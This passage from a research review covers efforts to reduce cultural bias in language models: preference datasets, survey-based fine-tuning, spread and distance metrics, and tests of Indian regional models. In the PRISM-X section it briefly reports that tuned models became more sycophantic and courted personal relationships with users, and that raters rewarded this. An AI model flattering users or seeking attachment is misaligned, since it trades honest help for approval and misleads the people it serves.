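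Training sometimes damaged the models. One started producing counting sequences, and some trained on PRISM's short answers replied "no" to almost everything. The researchers prevented this by strengthening the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point.

These results are good evidence that a model can't learn a preference from answers that don't differ on it. They are weaker evidence about reducing cultural bias:

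- GPT-4o supplied the preferences, and no human raters took part in the training experiment. A rater who always wants the most traditional answer is also much easier to learn from than real people, whose choices centred on balanced answers.
- The same judge labelled the data and scored the results. It agreed with hand-made labels 86% of the time on one axis and 78% on the other, so a trained model may have picked up some of the judge's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues point out that this hardly affects the negative result, since training on independently drawn answers mostly failed to teach even the judge's own preferences.
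- The experiment measured whether a model can learn a value on request. It did not test whether a deployed model became less biased for anyone.
- The survey covered five countries, and the experiment covered only the map's two axes. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the evidence for their sampling method weaker for this second reason.

The method also depends on how well the model represents diverse values. If it represents the way a religious person would comfort a friend in a shallow or stereotyped way, raters will see four different answers and still not find a good one.

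### Community Alignment and PRISM

Community Alignment contains people's choices among more varied answers of this kind. In 2025, 3,603 people in the same five countries talked with Llama 3.3 and chose the best of four answers at each turn. In the first turn, three answers came from the new method and the fourth was the normal reply. Participants responded to some prepared prompts and wrote others themselves, after the researchers asked them to talk about something that mattered to them or represented their values. They explained their reasons for 44% of the choices.

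*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes the most diverse public collection before it, from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers. They rated different models' answers in conversations that were often about values or controversial subjects.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Participants | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 | 5 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
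| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts that at least ten people judged | None | 2,582 |
| Source of the answers | 21 models, independently | One model, mostly written together |

PRISM seems far more international, but most of its countries have very few participants. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine came from India, nine from Japan, one from Brazil and none from Zimbabwe, while more than 40% came from the United States and the United Kingdom. One participant is too few to train a model on Brazilian preferences. Community Alignment has 703 participants from Brazil and 1,192 from India, but none from Africa, the Middle East or East Asia.

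Its participants are also unusual within their own countries. All had to know some English, because the instructions and explanations were in English. In the Indian sample, 69% were men, 74% were under 35, and only 15% had no education beyond secondary school. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The researchers recruited a second round of participants to correct some of this and selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They could not balance it by education and warn against treating it as fully representative. Neither dataset records the preferences of people such as Indian farmers who speak only Hindi, whom a Western default serves badly.

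### Models trained on the two datasets

Agarwal and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether training on Community Alignment brings a model closer to a country's culture. They used DPO to tune one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama on the Indian participants' choices and another on the Brazilian participants' choices, using only conversations that participants had started themselves. Both models then answered 900 dilemmas, such as whether to give bonuses by merit or equally. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini rated the answers on nine cultural dimensions, and the researchers compared the average ratings with each country's scores in GLOBE, a study of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies.

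Training on Community Alignment brought the model moderately closer to India and no closer to Brazil. Lack of data probably doesn't explain the Brazilian result, since the Brazilian model had 32,648 training pairs. The dataset Agarwal and colleagues generated from survey answers did better in both countries with fewer pairs.

They also showed answers from the two kinds of model to 72 people in India and Brazil and asked which were more typical of their country's values. Indian participants chose the survey-based model 62% of the time. Brazilian participants chose it 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a tie. Everyone saw only the dilemmas on which the models differed most, so the gap in ordinary use is probably smaller.

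Zhang and colleagues' survey may explain why the gains were small. If Indians disagree among themselves about as much as Brazilians do, and over the same things, training on all the Indian participants' choices together mostly averages out their differences. The model may then learn a general preference for good answers and little that is specifically Indian. GLOBE is also an odd target, because it measures managers' views of their society, which Community Alignment's participants were not expressing. The participants' choices may be more useful for adapting a model to individuals or to groups within a country, such as religious users.

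In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries two years after the original study. Each participant talked with four models without knowing which was which. Three were based on the same small Llama: an untuned version, one tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings together, and one that also adapted to the participant's own earlier ratings. The fourth was an untuned Llama with a description of the participant in its prompt, and in half of the cases it was a larger model.

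| Model | Chosen after the first answer | Rating compared with untuned model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on everyone's ratings and adapted to the user | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Untuned | 22.0% | – |
| Untuned, with a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Three quarters of the gain in ratings came from the pooled data, and adapting to the individual added only about 1.5 points. The advantage also held for conversations about emotional well-being, which the training data did not cover.

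However, much of the gain may come from longer answers. The tuned models' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the untuned model, and every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 1.57. When Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the pooled model's advantage became much smaller. The model given a description of the user wrote the shortest answers, which explains much of its poor result.

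The tuned models also became more sycophantic, by half a point on a 10-point scale, and wrote more as if seeking a personal relationship with the user. Participants gave higher ratings for both traits. The experiment therefore shows that training on ratings from many countries produces answers people like somewhat better. Average ratings across all participants can't show whether the training narrowed the gap between well-served and badly served countries.

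*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) used PRISM's data country by country to train reward models, which predict which answer a person will prefer. Filtering and weighting the data improved the predictions on the overall test set. A developer would still have to use those predictions to train a chatbot before users saw any difference.

Community Alignment may carry less risk of teaching models to flatter than two other preference datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers. The share of pairs in which they preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5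 in Community Alignment.

In Community Alignment, the two answers were equally agreeable in 70% of the pairs, which explains part of the contrast. But even when the answers differed, people preferred the more agreeable one only 52% of the time, compared with 59% in each of the other two datasets. Several of the researchers also helped build Community Alignment. They analyzed people's choices and did not test a chatbot trained on them.

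### Aya and collections from Africa and India

Aya, led by the research group Cohere For AI, is the largest effort to gather training examples from native speakers. Over a year, 2,997 people from 110 countries wrote or corrected about 204,000 pairs of requests and answers in 65 languages (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, *Aya Dataset*, 2024). *Aya Model* (2024) describes the model trained on these examples. One language, Wolof, had to be left out of the training.

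Aya's participants wrote the answers themselves, so they were not limited to what a model had offered them. This avoids the problem of the grieving user, but writing an answer takes much more work than choosing one of four. Aya averages about 3,100 pairs per language, several times the number of preference pairs per language in CARE. These figures don't measure how far the contributions reduced a model's cultural bias. Measuring that would require comparing models trained with and without the native speakers' examples on tests of values or local knowledge.

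Other community collections mainly supply test questions or missing facts. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) is a test set of 7,500 question-and-answer pairs by native speakers of 15 African languages. Open-weight models scored close to zero on its open-ended questions about images when the questions were in an African language or spoken aloud. Control tests also showed large gaps in basic language ability between English and the African languages, so cultural data alone would probably not fix these failures.

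*Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (2025) combined web sources with contributions from communities in nine countries, including Ghana, India and Indonesia. The communities added roughly 200 good items per concept that the other sources had missed. Landmarks and historical events, already among the best-documented subjects, still made up about 90% of the collected data.

In India, people have often corrected or tested what models write. For *Pragyaan* (2025), they revised machine-generated training examples in Indian languages, which the researchers considered critical to making the examples culturally accurate. *UPDESH* (2025) generated training data for 13 languages of the region and tested the resulting models on 4,399 questions that reflect what local people want to know about health, education, money and law. Because the training data were synthetic, even a large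 improvement on those questions would not show how much training on data from the communities themselves helps.

### Turning preferences into written rules

Developers can also use people's preferences without training on them directly. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the models' intended behaviour. The participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some rules where they did not.

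*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI project, turned participants' values into explicit scoring criteria for contested prompts. Scores based on these criteria predicted how people would rank answers outside the data used to build the criteria, and they revealed differences between models in the GPT-5 family. Written criteria are easier to inspect than thousands of choices, because a reader can see that people preferred an answer for its respect for elders and not for its length. But a single set of criteria gives everyone the same default. It can help a grieving religious user only if the criteria require the model to find out what kind of comfort the user wants.

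## Fine-tuning on survey answers

Paying people to rate answers is slow and expensive, but the World Values Survey already contains the opinions of tens of thousands of people, so several research groups have trained models directly on survey answers. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the earliest versions of this method.

CultureLLM used 50 survey questions on subjects such as migration, religion and ethics, and took the average answer for each of nine cultures, defined by language. Jordan and Iraq represented Arabic culture, for example, and Mexico and Argentina represented Spanish culture. Because 50 examples gave uneven results, GPT-4 reworded each question about ten times while the answer stayed the same. A filter removed rewordings that changed the meaning, but it missed some. In one published example, the goal of making one's parents proud became a wish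 to "bring vanity to my parents".

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 separately for each culture, at about $6 per model. The tuned models' average F1 score was 8.1% higher than the original's across 59 test sets. A single model trained on all nine cultures gained about half as much, and Llama 2 gained about 2%. Adding more than 500 reworded questions made the results worse.

Hardly any of these test sets asked about values. Most required models to recognise offensive language, hate speech, threats or spam. Li and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 often declined to judge a message without more context, while the tuned models gave a clear answer. A model that learns to give clear answers will do better on such tests even if it has learned nothing about Turkey or Bangladesh.

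Adilazuarda and colleagues found signs of this effect when they repeated the method with newer models. Survey training reduced the share of unusable replies from 21.2% to 10.8% for the instruction-following Llama and from 11.8% to zero for Gemma. Even so, Llama became slightly worse at recognising offensive language. CultureLLM's reported gain is therefore weak evidence of reduced cultural bias. Later studies have compared models with survey respondents instead.

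### Distance and spread

In this invented example, 100 people answer a question on a four-point scale, and a model answers it 100 times before fine-tuning and 100 times after.

| Answer | People | Model before | Model after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | 10 | 90 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The Wasserstein distance is the average number of steps that the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the people's answers. If F(k) is the share of answers at k or below, the distance is:

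W₁ = sum over k of |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|

Among the people, 10% answer 1, 30% answer 2 or lower, and 80% answer 3 or lower. Before fine-tuning, the model's corresponding shares are 50%, 80% and 90%, so the distance is 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.0. After fine-tuning, they are 0%, 10% and 100%, which halves the distance to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5.

Spread retention is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the people's answers. The standard deviation is 0.87 for the people, 0.98 for the model before fine-tuning and 0.30 afterwards, so spread retention falls from 1.12 to 0.34. After fine-tuning, the model's answers are centred near the people's, which reduces the distance, but they hardly vary.

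Accuracy also rises. Before fine-tuning, 18% of the model's answers match that of a randomly chosen person, and afterwards 47% do, even though the model has no information about any individual. A program that always answered 3 would do slightly better, at 50%.

### Training on the worst-served groups

Czolgowski and Iyasele, in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tried to correct a model only where it did worst. They defined 63 personas by country (China, the United States or Slovakia), sex, age and education, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium education level. Slovakia stood in for Poland because the seventh wave of the survey has no Polish data. Three models each answered 100 times as each persona, rating how important God was in their life from 1 to 10.

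The table gives the average Wasserstein distance, divided by 9 so that it runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B (Polish) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma3-12B (American) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-4B (Chinese) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model did best on its own country or the nearest substitute, and Qwen did worst on China. Gemma answered 7 for nearly everyone.

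For Bielik, the five worst-served personas were all American. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained it on the most common answers that people in each of those five groups gave to 236 other questions, none about religion. Training on the resulting 1,180 pairs took under 14 minutes on one GPU. On the question about God, the distance fell for all five personas, by 16.8% on average.

The same method failed for Qwen. After training on 1,003 pairs, the average distance for its five worst-served personas, all Chinese, rose by 13.9%. With only five personas, this increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers did not fine-tune Gemma because the software they used to run it gave no access to its weights.

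Bielik's success also looks different once the other 58 personas are included.

| Group | Number of personas | Average change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Americans in the training data | 5 | −16.8% |
| Other Americans | 12 | +6.3% |
| Slovaks | 23 | −10.4% |
| Chinese | 23 | +50.2% |

Before training, the five worst-served personas were Americans aged 18 to 64. Afterwards, all five were Chinese, and four of them were aged 65 or over. The largest distance rose from 0.365 to 0.439. Weighting the published changes by the number of personas gives an average distance of about 0.245 across all 63, up from 0.232. This small increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign of an overall improvement.

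Czolgowski and Iyasele think Bielik learned patterns in how Americans answer surveys, because it improved on a subject that the training data left out. If so, the other American personas should have improved too, but half of them got worse. Their other explanation, that training pushed Bielik's answers about God upwards for everyone, fits better. This helped in Slovakia, where people are fairly religious, and hurt in China, where 52% of respondents chose 1. The experiment used one question and three countries, so results may differ on other subjects.

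### How much a rise in accuracy proves

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) ran a larger test with 12 countries and 21 survey questions, 15 for training and six for testing. Each model received a roughly 60-word description of a real respondent, covering age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and general values, and had to predict that person's answer. For DPO, the preferred answer was the respondent's own, and the rejected one came from someone who had answered differently.

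The table shows the results on 10,000 answers to the six test questions. Tulu 3 is a 70-billion-parameter model built from Llama 3.1.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Wasserstein distance | Spread retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 49.7% → 57.9% | 0.69 → 0.55 | 0.64 → 0.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, SFT | 38.4% → 52.9% | 1.01 → 0.89 | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, DPO | 38.4% → 53.0% | 1.01 → 0.73 | 0.73 → 0.62 |

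The gains of 8 to 15 points on new questions are less impressive when compared with simple rules. A program that always gave each question's most common answer across the 12 countries, regardless of the respondent, would be right 52.6% of the time. Both tuned Qwen models score about the same, as does GPT-4o without any survey training (52.8%).

Giving the most common answer in each country would be right 63.2% of the time. Tulu's 57.9% lies halfway between the two baselines. That is respectable for questions it had not seen, because the country baseline takes its answers from the test data. But Tulu still scored lower than that baseline despite having a description of every respondent, while the baseline used only their country. Tulu's score is also uncertain (95% confidence interval 52.0% to 63.8%) because the test contains only 71 combinations of country and question.

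Qwen's gain came almost entirely from two of the six questions, which ask whether homosexuality is justifiable and whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. Before training, Qwen predicted the right answer 10% of the time on the first and 19% on the second, although most respondents worldwide reject wife-beating outright. DPO raised these figures to 48% and 63%. On the other four questions, its accuracy changed by between −1 and +5 points. Training may have done more to correct an unusual weakness in how Qwen used a ten-point moral scale than to teach it about the twelve cultures.

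The fall in Wasserstein distance is better evidence of improvement than the accuracy gain, because always giving the majority's answer does not bring the distance to zero. All three runs reduced the distance, so the tuned models' answers were closer overall to those of real populations. However, the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B, which had neither instruction tuning nor survey training, had the lowest distance of any model, 0.52. The difference from Tulu's 0.55 is well within the margin of error, but it suggests that survey training mostly undid damage from earlier stages.

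### One answer for all Nigerians

The most accurate model's answers had, on average, half the spread of the human answers, but this varied greatly by country. The table shows some of the results for the tuned Tulu.

| Country | Accuracy | Spread retention |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 68.2% | 0.28 |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 0.16 |
| Nigeria | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| China | 53.9% | 0.60 |
| Great Britain | 53.5% | 0.87 |
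| United States | 53.1% | 0.73 |

The model gave almost all Nigerians the same answers, which were often right because many Nigerians hold the majority view. Its higher accuracy for Nigerians than for Americans therefore does not by itself show that it served Nigerians better.

Survey training caused only part of this loss. In the pretrained Llama, Ziaei found nearly the same spread retention for the five Western countries (1.21) and the other seven (1.22). Instruction tuning reduced it to 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the others. Preference tuning then raised these figures slightly, to 0.86 and 0.49, and survey training lowered them to 0.76 and 0.33. Most of the gap therefore came from the general training that makes a model useful as an assistant, and survey training widened it.

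A value of 1 is also a high standard for a model that gives a single best guess per person, because people with identical descriptions often disagree and the guesses can't reflect that. Ziaei estimates that ideal guesses from these descriptions would have a spread retention of about 0.31 on average. Tulu's spread retention was above the country's estimate in all five Western countries but below it in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya. In those three, its guesses missed even differences of opinion that could have been predicted from the descriptions.

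Always taking a model's most probable answer can reduce spread by itself. To check for this, Ziaei sampled answers according to each DPO-trained model's probabilities. Tulu's spread retention rose only from 0.50 to 0.51, and Qwen's from 0.62 to 0.65. After DPO training, these models gave one answer such a high probability that sampling seldom produced another.

The most extreme case was the question about wife-beating, where both the tuned Tulu and GPT-4o answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents. Kenyans' average answer was 3.44 on a scale where 1 means "never" and 10 means "always". That answer mispredicts what Kenyans tell pollsters, although few people would want a chatbot to give different advice.

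### Spread within a country and differences between countries

Spread retention doesn't measure whether a model tells countries apart, because a model can lose the variation within countries and keep the differences between them, or the reverse. If half the people in each of two countries answer "yes" and half answer "no", opinion varies as much as it can within each country, but the countries don't differ. If everyone in one country answers "yes" and everyone in the other answers "no", the countries differ completely, but opinion doesn't vary within either.

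In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) studied how much models' answers vary across countries. They fine-tuned six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on the answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries. The models then answered as 80 other people from each country. The alignment score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how close the model's answer is to the real person's, with partial credit for near misses. The diversity score measures how much answers differ, on average, between two personas from different countries.

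Real people had a diversity score of 37.9. The table shows the models' scores before fine-tuning, after training on all 14 countries, and after training without the United States and Australia.

| Model | Before | All 14 countries | Without US and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3 | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1 | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
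| Qwen-3 | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Alignment rose in every case, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, while diversity fell below 11. In the clearest example, Gemma's alignment rose by 2.2 points when the two Western countries were left out of its training data, even though it gave virtually the same answer to everyone. A model can evidently score higher on alignment without distinguishing one culture from another.

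The human score of 37.9 reflects disagreement within countries as well as differences between them. If two countries were each split evenly between two answers, people from different countries would disagree half the time, so the diversity score would be 50 even though the countries were identical. A moderate fall in the score could therefore come from a loss of either kind of variety, but a model can score near zero only by losing both.

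Zhang, Xu and Zhang also counted how many different options each model chose per question. Human respondents' answers covered 3.6 options on average, the untuned models' 2.1 to 2.7, and the tuned models' 1.1 to 1.7. The option the tuned models favored was not always the most popular one among respondents. For example, 54% of respondents said they trusted people of another nationality somewhat and 27% said not very much, but nearly all the tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time.

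The researchers suggest that the answer the models settled on is a safe compromise because it is close to what most people said. But it was not the best single answer by their own scoring rule, under which "trust somewhat" would have earned about 79 points out of 100 and "do not trust very much" about 74. The training data may be partly responsible, because the researchers deliberately chose people with varied answers, which can make a minority view look more common than it is.

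Fine-tuning without data from the United States and Australia lowered alignment with the worst-served group of Nigerians in all six models. Training on all 14 countries lowered it in three models and raised it in the other three. The largest fall was for Qwen-2.5, from 51.5 to 37.6. The paper reports that fine-tuning harmed this group across all model families, but that is true only of the training that excluded the two countries.

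The models saw the same 31 questions in training and testing, so the experiment did not test whether the alignment gains extend to new questions. The researchers also recorded only each model's most probable answer. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to give each answer a probability that matches how often people choose it, so some of the missing variety may still have been in the models' probabilities. Ziaei's check with random sampling covered only models trained with DPO.

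### Mixing in an untuned model

The simplest remedy is to mix in answers from another model. Ziaei took 5% of the simulated answers from an untuned Qwen and the rest from the tuned Tulu. On the 8,005 answers set aside for this test, spread retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62, the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.54 to 0.51, and accuracy dropped by 1.3 points. Nigeria's spread retention rose from 0.13 to 0.36, still lower than any Western country's before mixing.

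Part of the recovered spread is probably noise. If a model answers 1 for everyone on a ten-point scale, changing 5% of those answers to 8 raises the standard deviation from 0 to 1.5. The standard deviation of Nigerians' real answers to the wife-beating question is 2.0, so a few arbitrary answers could seem to restore three quarters of the spread. The slightly smaller Wasserstein distance suggests that mixing did some good, but much less than the change in spread retention implies.

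Ziaei also trained Qwen with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a reward for each. A reward for matching the respondent's answer had almost no effect. Another reward, which was larger for answers that more people in the country had chosen, reduced spread retention from 0.73 to 0.21. It was meant to teach the model the whole distribution of answers, but the most popular answer always earned the most, so the model learned to repeat it.

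Ziaei had GPT-4o estimate the percentage chance of each option for each person, instead of giving one answer, and drew an answer from those estimates. This restored the spread on the wife-beating question, where spread retention rose from 0.00 to 1.02. Across all six questions, however, retention overshot the human spread, rising from 0.61 to 1.34, and accuracy fell by 12 points. On the importance of family, where nearly everyone agrees, GPT-4o's answers had twice the human spread. Nobody has yet reported whether asking for percentages would work on a model fine-tuned on survey answers.

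### Training on the whole distribution

A more direct approach is to make the distribution itself the training target. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, gave models a question and a country, and trained them to divide their probability among the options as that country's respondents had. In the four-point example above, the target would be 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%. Training reduces the following quantity, in which P is the share or probability of each answer:

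loss = sum over k of P_people(k) × log( P_people(k) ÷ P_model(k) )

The loss becomes very large when a model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose. Always predicting the majority answer is therefore a bad strategy here, although it was the best one under Ziaei's reward.

Cao and colleagues trained seven models on survey answers from 46 countries and tested them on countries and questions they had not seen. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the average similarity to the real answer distributions rose from 0.613 to 0.823, where 1 is a perfect match. In African countries left out of the training data, it reached 0.881 on familiar questions and 0.783 on new ones. The training evidently generalized better to new countries than to new questions.

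Cao and colleagues also ran a control that most other studies lack, replacing the country in each test prompt with one chosen at random. The tuned Llama still scored 0.786, so about four fifths of its improvement did not depend on naming the right country. Across the seven models, this share ranged from about half to nine tenths, which means they mostly learned how people in general answer surveys.

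The models did learn something about countries, though. Naming the right country instead of a random one raised the average similarity by at most 0.014 before training and by 0.015 to 0.037 after. This comparison may slightly understate the effect, because a randomly chosen country sometimes resembles the right one. Still, all the models' predictions varied less from country to country than the real answers did.

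This method addresses the cause of the lost spread of answers within countries more convincingly than the others do. Its use is narrow, however, because it trains a model to predict what percentage of respondents choose each answer to a multiple-choice question. A user who asks for help with a letter needs one reply, and the method doesn't determine what that reply should be.

### Adding stories about norms

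Adilazuarda and colleagues suspected that survey answers contain too little context to teach a model how cultures differ in practice, so they added NormAd's short stories about local manners to the training data for each model's ten cultural versions.

To measure distinctiveness, they tested all ten versions on every culture's offensive-language data. For each culture, they divided the score of its own version by the best version's score, then averaged the ten results. A value of 1 means that every culture's own version did best or tied for best.

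| Model | Distinctiveness, survey only | With norm stories | Offensive-language F1, survey only | With norm stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.89 | 29.6 | 40.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 39.2 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.94 | 48.1 | 47.7 |

Only Llama improved substantially. Adding Wikipedia articles to the stories brought its distinctiveness back down to 0.76 and left the other two models below their survey-only scores, so more cultural material did not reliably help. The stories did reverse some of the damage to factual knowledge, since Llama's MMLU score rose from 42.8 with survey data alone to 50.4 with survey data and stories.

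The distinctiveness measure has a serious weakness, because it would equal 1 if all ten versions of a model behaved identically and so tied on every test. A high value can therefore mean either that the versions are well adapted to their own cultures or that they hardly differ. Qwen's 0.92 is especially hard to interpret. For Llama, each culture's own version also ranked higher on that culture's test after the researchers added the stories, which supports their reading. Some of the improvement may again have come from fewer unusable replies, and the experiment did not measure the spread of opinion within any culture.

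### Training on simulated social interactions

In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) trained models on simulated conversations instead of survey answers. They reasoned that people pick up values by taking part in social life, so a model might learn them from conversations. A large Llama model played both characters in everyday scenes adapted to China, Germany, Japan, Mexico or the United Kingdom. One adaptation moved a scene from a London bar to a teahouse in Suzhou. Another model then described the intention behind each remark and judged whether it reflected a cultural expectation.

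The researchers trained seven smaller models on the conversations and intentions, and tested them on 44 World Values Survey questions with descriptions of 1,000 respondents per country. Llama3.1 8B improved most, with its accuracy rising from 31.6% to 39.7% and its divergence from the real distributions falling from 0.601 to 0.511. The divergence fell by 0.043 for two small Qwen models and by less than 0.025 for two small Llama models. It barely changed for Mistral and rose slightly for the largest Qwen model.

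To find out whether the social content mattered, Liu and colleagues trained the same Llama model on conversations about mathematics. This reduced the divergence by 0.019, about a fifth of the improvement from the social conversations, so most of the gain depended on the social content. Social conversations without the descriptions of intentions produced about a third of the gain, and the descriptions alone produced none.

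This is encouraging because the model improved on survey questions without training on any survey answers, so it can't have memorised the majority's choices. But before the large Llama wrote the conversations, it received summaries of each country's values, taken from Hofstede's dimensions and the cultural map. The training data may therefore contain national averages rewritten as dialogue, and the researchers acknowledge the risk of caricature. They did not compare the models with a majority-answer baseline or measure spread retention, so the accuracy of 39.7% could come from a better understanding of individual respondents or from giving more of them the same popular answer.

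## Models built for one country or language

Developers who build a model for one country or language mostly test it on language tasks such as summarising and classifying text. These tasks measure how well a model handles Hindi, for example, but not how accurately it describes life in India.

In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) compared six Indian models of 7 to 24 billion parameters with six global models: GPT-4o and five open-weight models similar in size to the Indian ones. Four of the Indian models started from global models in the comparison, so the effect of the Indian training can be estimated. They used two tests of values and two of practices.

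### Indian models and Indian opinion

The first values test placed the models on the cultural map, where India combines traditional values with survival values. No model matched India on both axes. When the prompt named no country, every Indian model was further from India on the map than the United States is.

Telling the models to answer as an average person in India moved the global models about 20% closer to India on average, but the Indian models only 6%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that regional training made the Indian models more rigid. The Indian models may also be worse at following instructions, since most models in the study handled Hindi instructions so badly that the researchers dropped them from this test. Translating only the questions into Hindi moved the Indian models 18% closer to India, but also closer to the United States.

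In tests covering China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, Yao and colleagues found that role-play prompts brought general, regional and fine-tuned models closer to people's values. A small random group of people still represented its community much better than the models did. The models' answers were also closer to what people thought their community believed than to what those people believed themselves.

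The second values test used 94 questions from Pew's international opinion surveys on which Indians and Americans differ. Agarwal and colleagues compared each model's probabilities for the answer options with the real answers in both countries. Because the two countries disagree more on some questions than on others, they scaled the result by the size of the disagreement and called it the normalized cultural alignment differential (nCAD):

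nCAD = [Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)] ÷ [1 − Sim(India, US)]

Sim is 1 for identical sets of answers and falls as they diverge. (It is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.) The score runs from −1, fully American, to +1, fully Indian. One question asks whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country:

| Answer | Indians | Americans | Sarvam-M (Indian model) |
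|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 30% | 4% | <1% |
| Somewhat good | 23% | 13% | <1% |
| Somewhat bad | 11% | 19% | 1% |
| Very bad | 17% | 63% | 98% |
| Refused to answer | 19% | <1% | <1% |

With these rounded figures, the similarity is about 0.23 between Sarvam-M and India, 0.59 between Sarvam-M and the United States, and 0.48 between the two countries. The score is therefore (0.23 − 0.59) ÷ 0.52, or about −0.7.

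Sarvam-M averaged −0.22 across all the questions. No model leaned significantly toward India with the ordinary prompt, and naming the country raised the average score by only 0.02. Three of the Indian models (Aryabhatta, Airavata and Gajendra) were close to neutral before the scaling.

But a neutral score is hard to interpret, because a model can get one by answering vaguely. On the question about military rule, a program that gave each of the five options a 20% chance would score about +0.6, because Indians' answers are spread out. The three neutral models were also close to guessing on some of the other tests, so their scores may be weak evidence of their values.

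The raw similarities, unlike the differential, show that all four Indian models with a known base model were closer to Indian opinion than that base model. Similarity to India rose from 0.33 for Mistral 3.1 to 0.44 for Sarvam-M, and from 0.23 for Google's Gemma to 0.59 for Aryabhatta. Similarity to American opinion also rose, by 0.12 for Sarvam-M and 0.23 for Aryabhatta. Regional training may have made the answers less one-sided, which would bring them closer to almost any population.

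### What Indian training did to knowledge

The tests of practices used 46 Indian and 20 American questions from CulturalBench, and stories about manners from NormAd. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on CulturalBench for each global model and for the Indian model built from it.

| Global model → Indian model | Indian questions, in English | American questions, in English | Indian questions, in Hindi | American questions, in Hindi |
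|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 | 58 → 55 | 70 → 75 |
| Llama-2 → Gajendra | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 | 27 → 29 | 32 → 31 |
| Llama-2 → Airavata | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 | 27 → 39 | 32 → 48 |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 | 40 → 49 | 53 → 65 |

When tested in English, three of the four Indian models scored lower on knowledge of India than the models they were built from. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that regional training displaces general knowledge without reliably adding local knowledge. A change of 2 or 3 points is only about one question out of 46, so the small changes deserve little weight. Agarwal and colleagues mark even these as statistically significant, apparently because they count each of the 120 repetitions of a question as a separate observation.

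In Hindi, by contrast, Airavata and Aryabhatta improved more on American questions (by 16 and 12 points) than on Indian ones (by 12 and 9). A model that had learned about India would have improved more on the Indian questions, so these two seem to have become better at reading Hindi. That helps people who write in Hindi but adds little cultural knowledge.

Sarvam-M had the largest loss, on NormAd. When a story said only that the scene took place in India, its accuracy on Indian customs was 35%, compared with 61% for Mistral 3.1. In one story, Emily passes the salt with her left hand, which many Indians would consider disrespectful. Mistral answered correctly and Sarvam-M did not. Sarvam-M also did worse when the prompt stated the relevant custom, scoring 64% against Mistral's 78%. Missing knowledge of India can't explain the second gap, so the training must have weakened some more general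 ability.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the Indian developers. Agarwal and colleagues used the official instruction-tuned versions of the global models, while the Indian developers often started from versions without instruction tuning. Part of the loss may therefore reflect the quality of the developers' instruction tuning rather than the effect of Indian text.

### Writing with an Indian model

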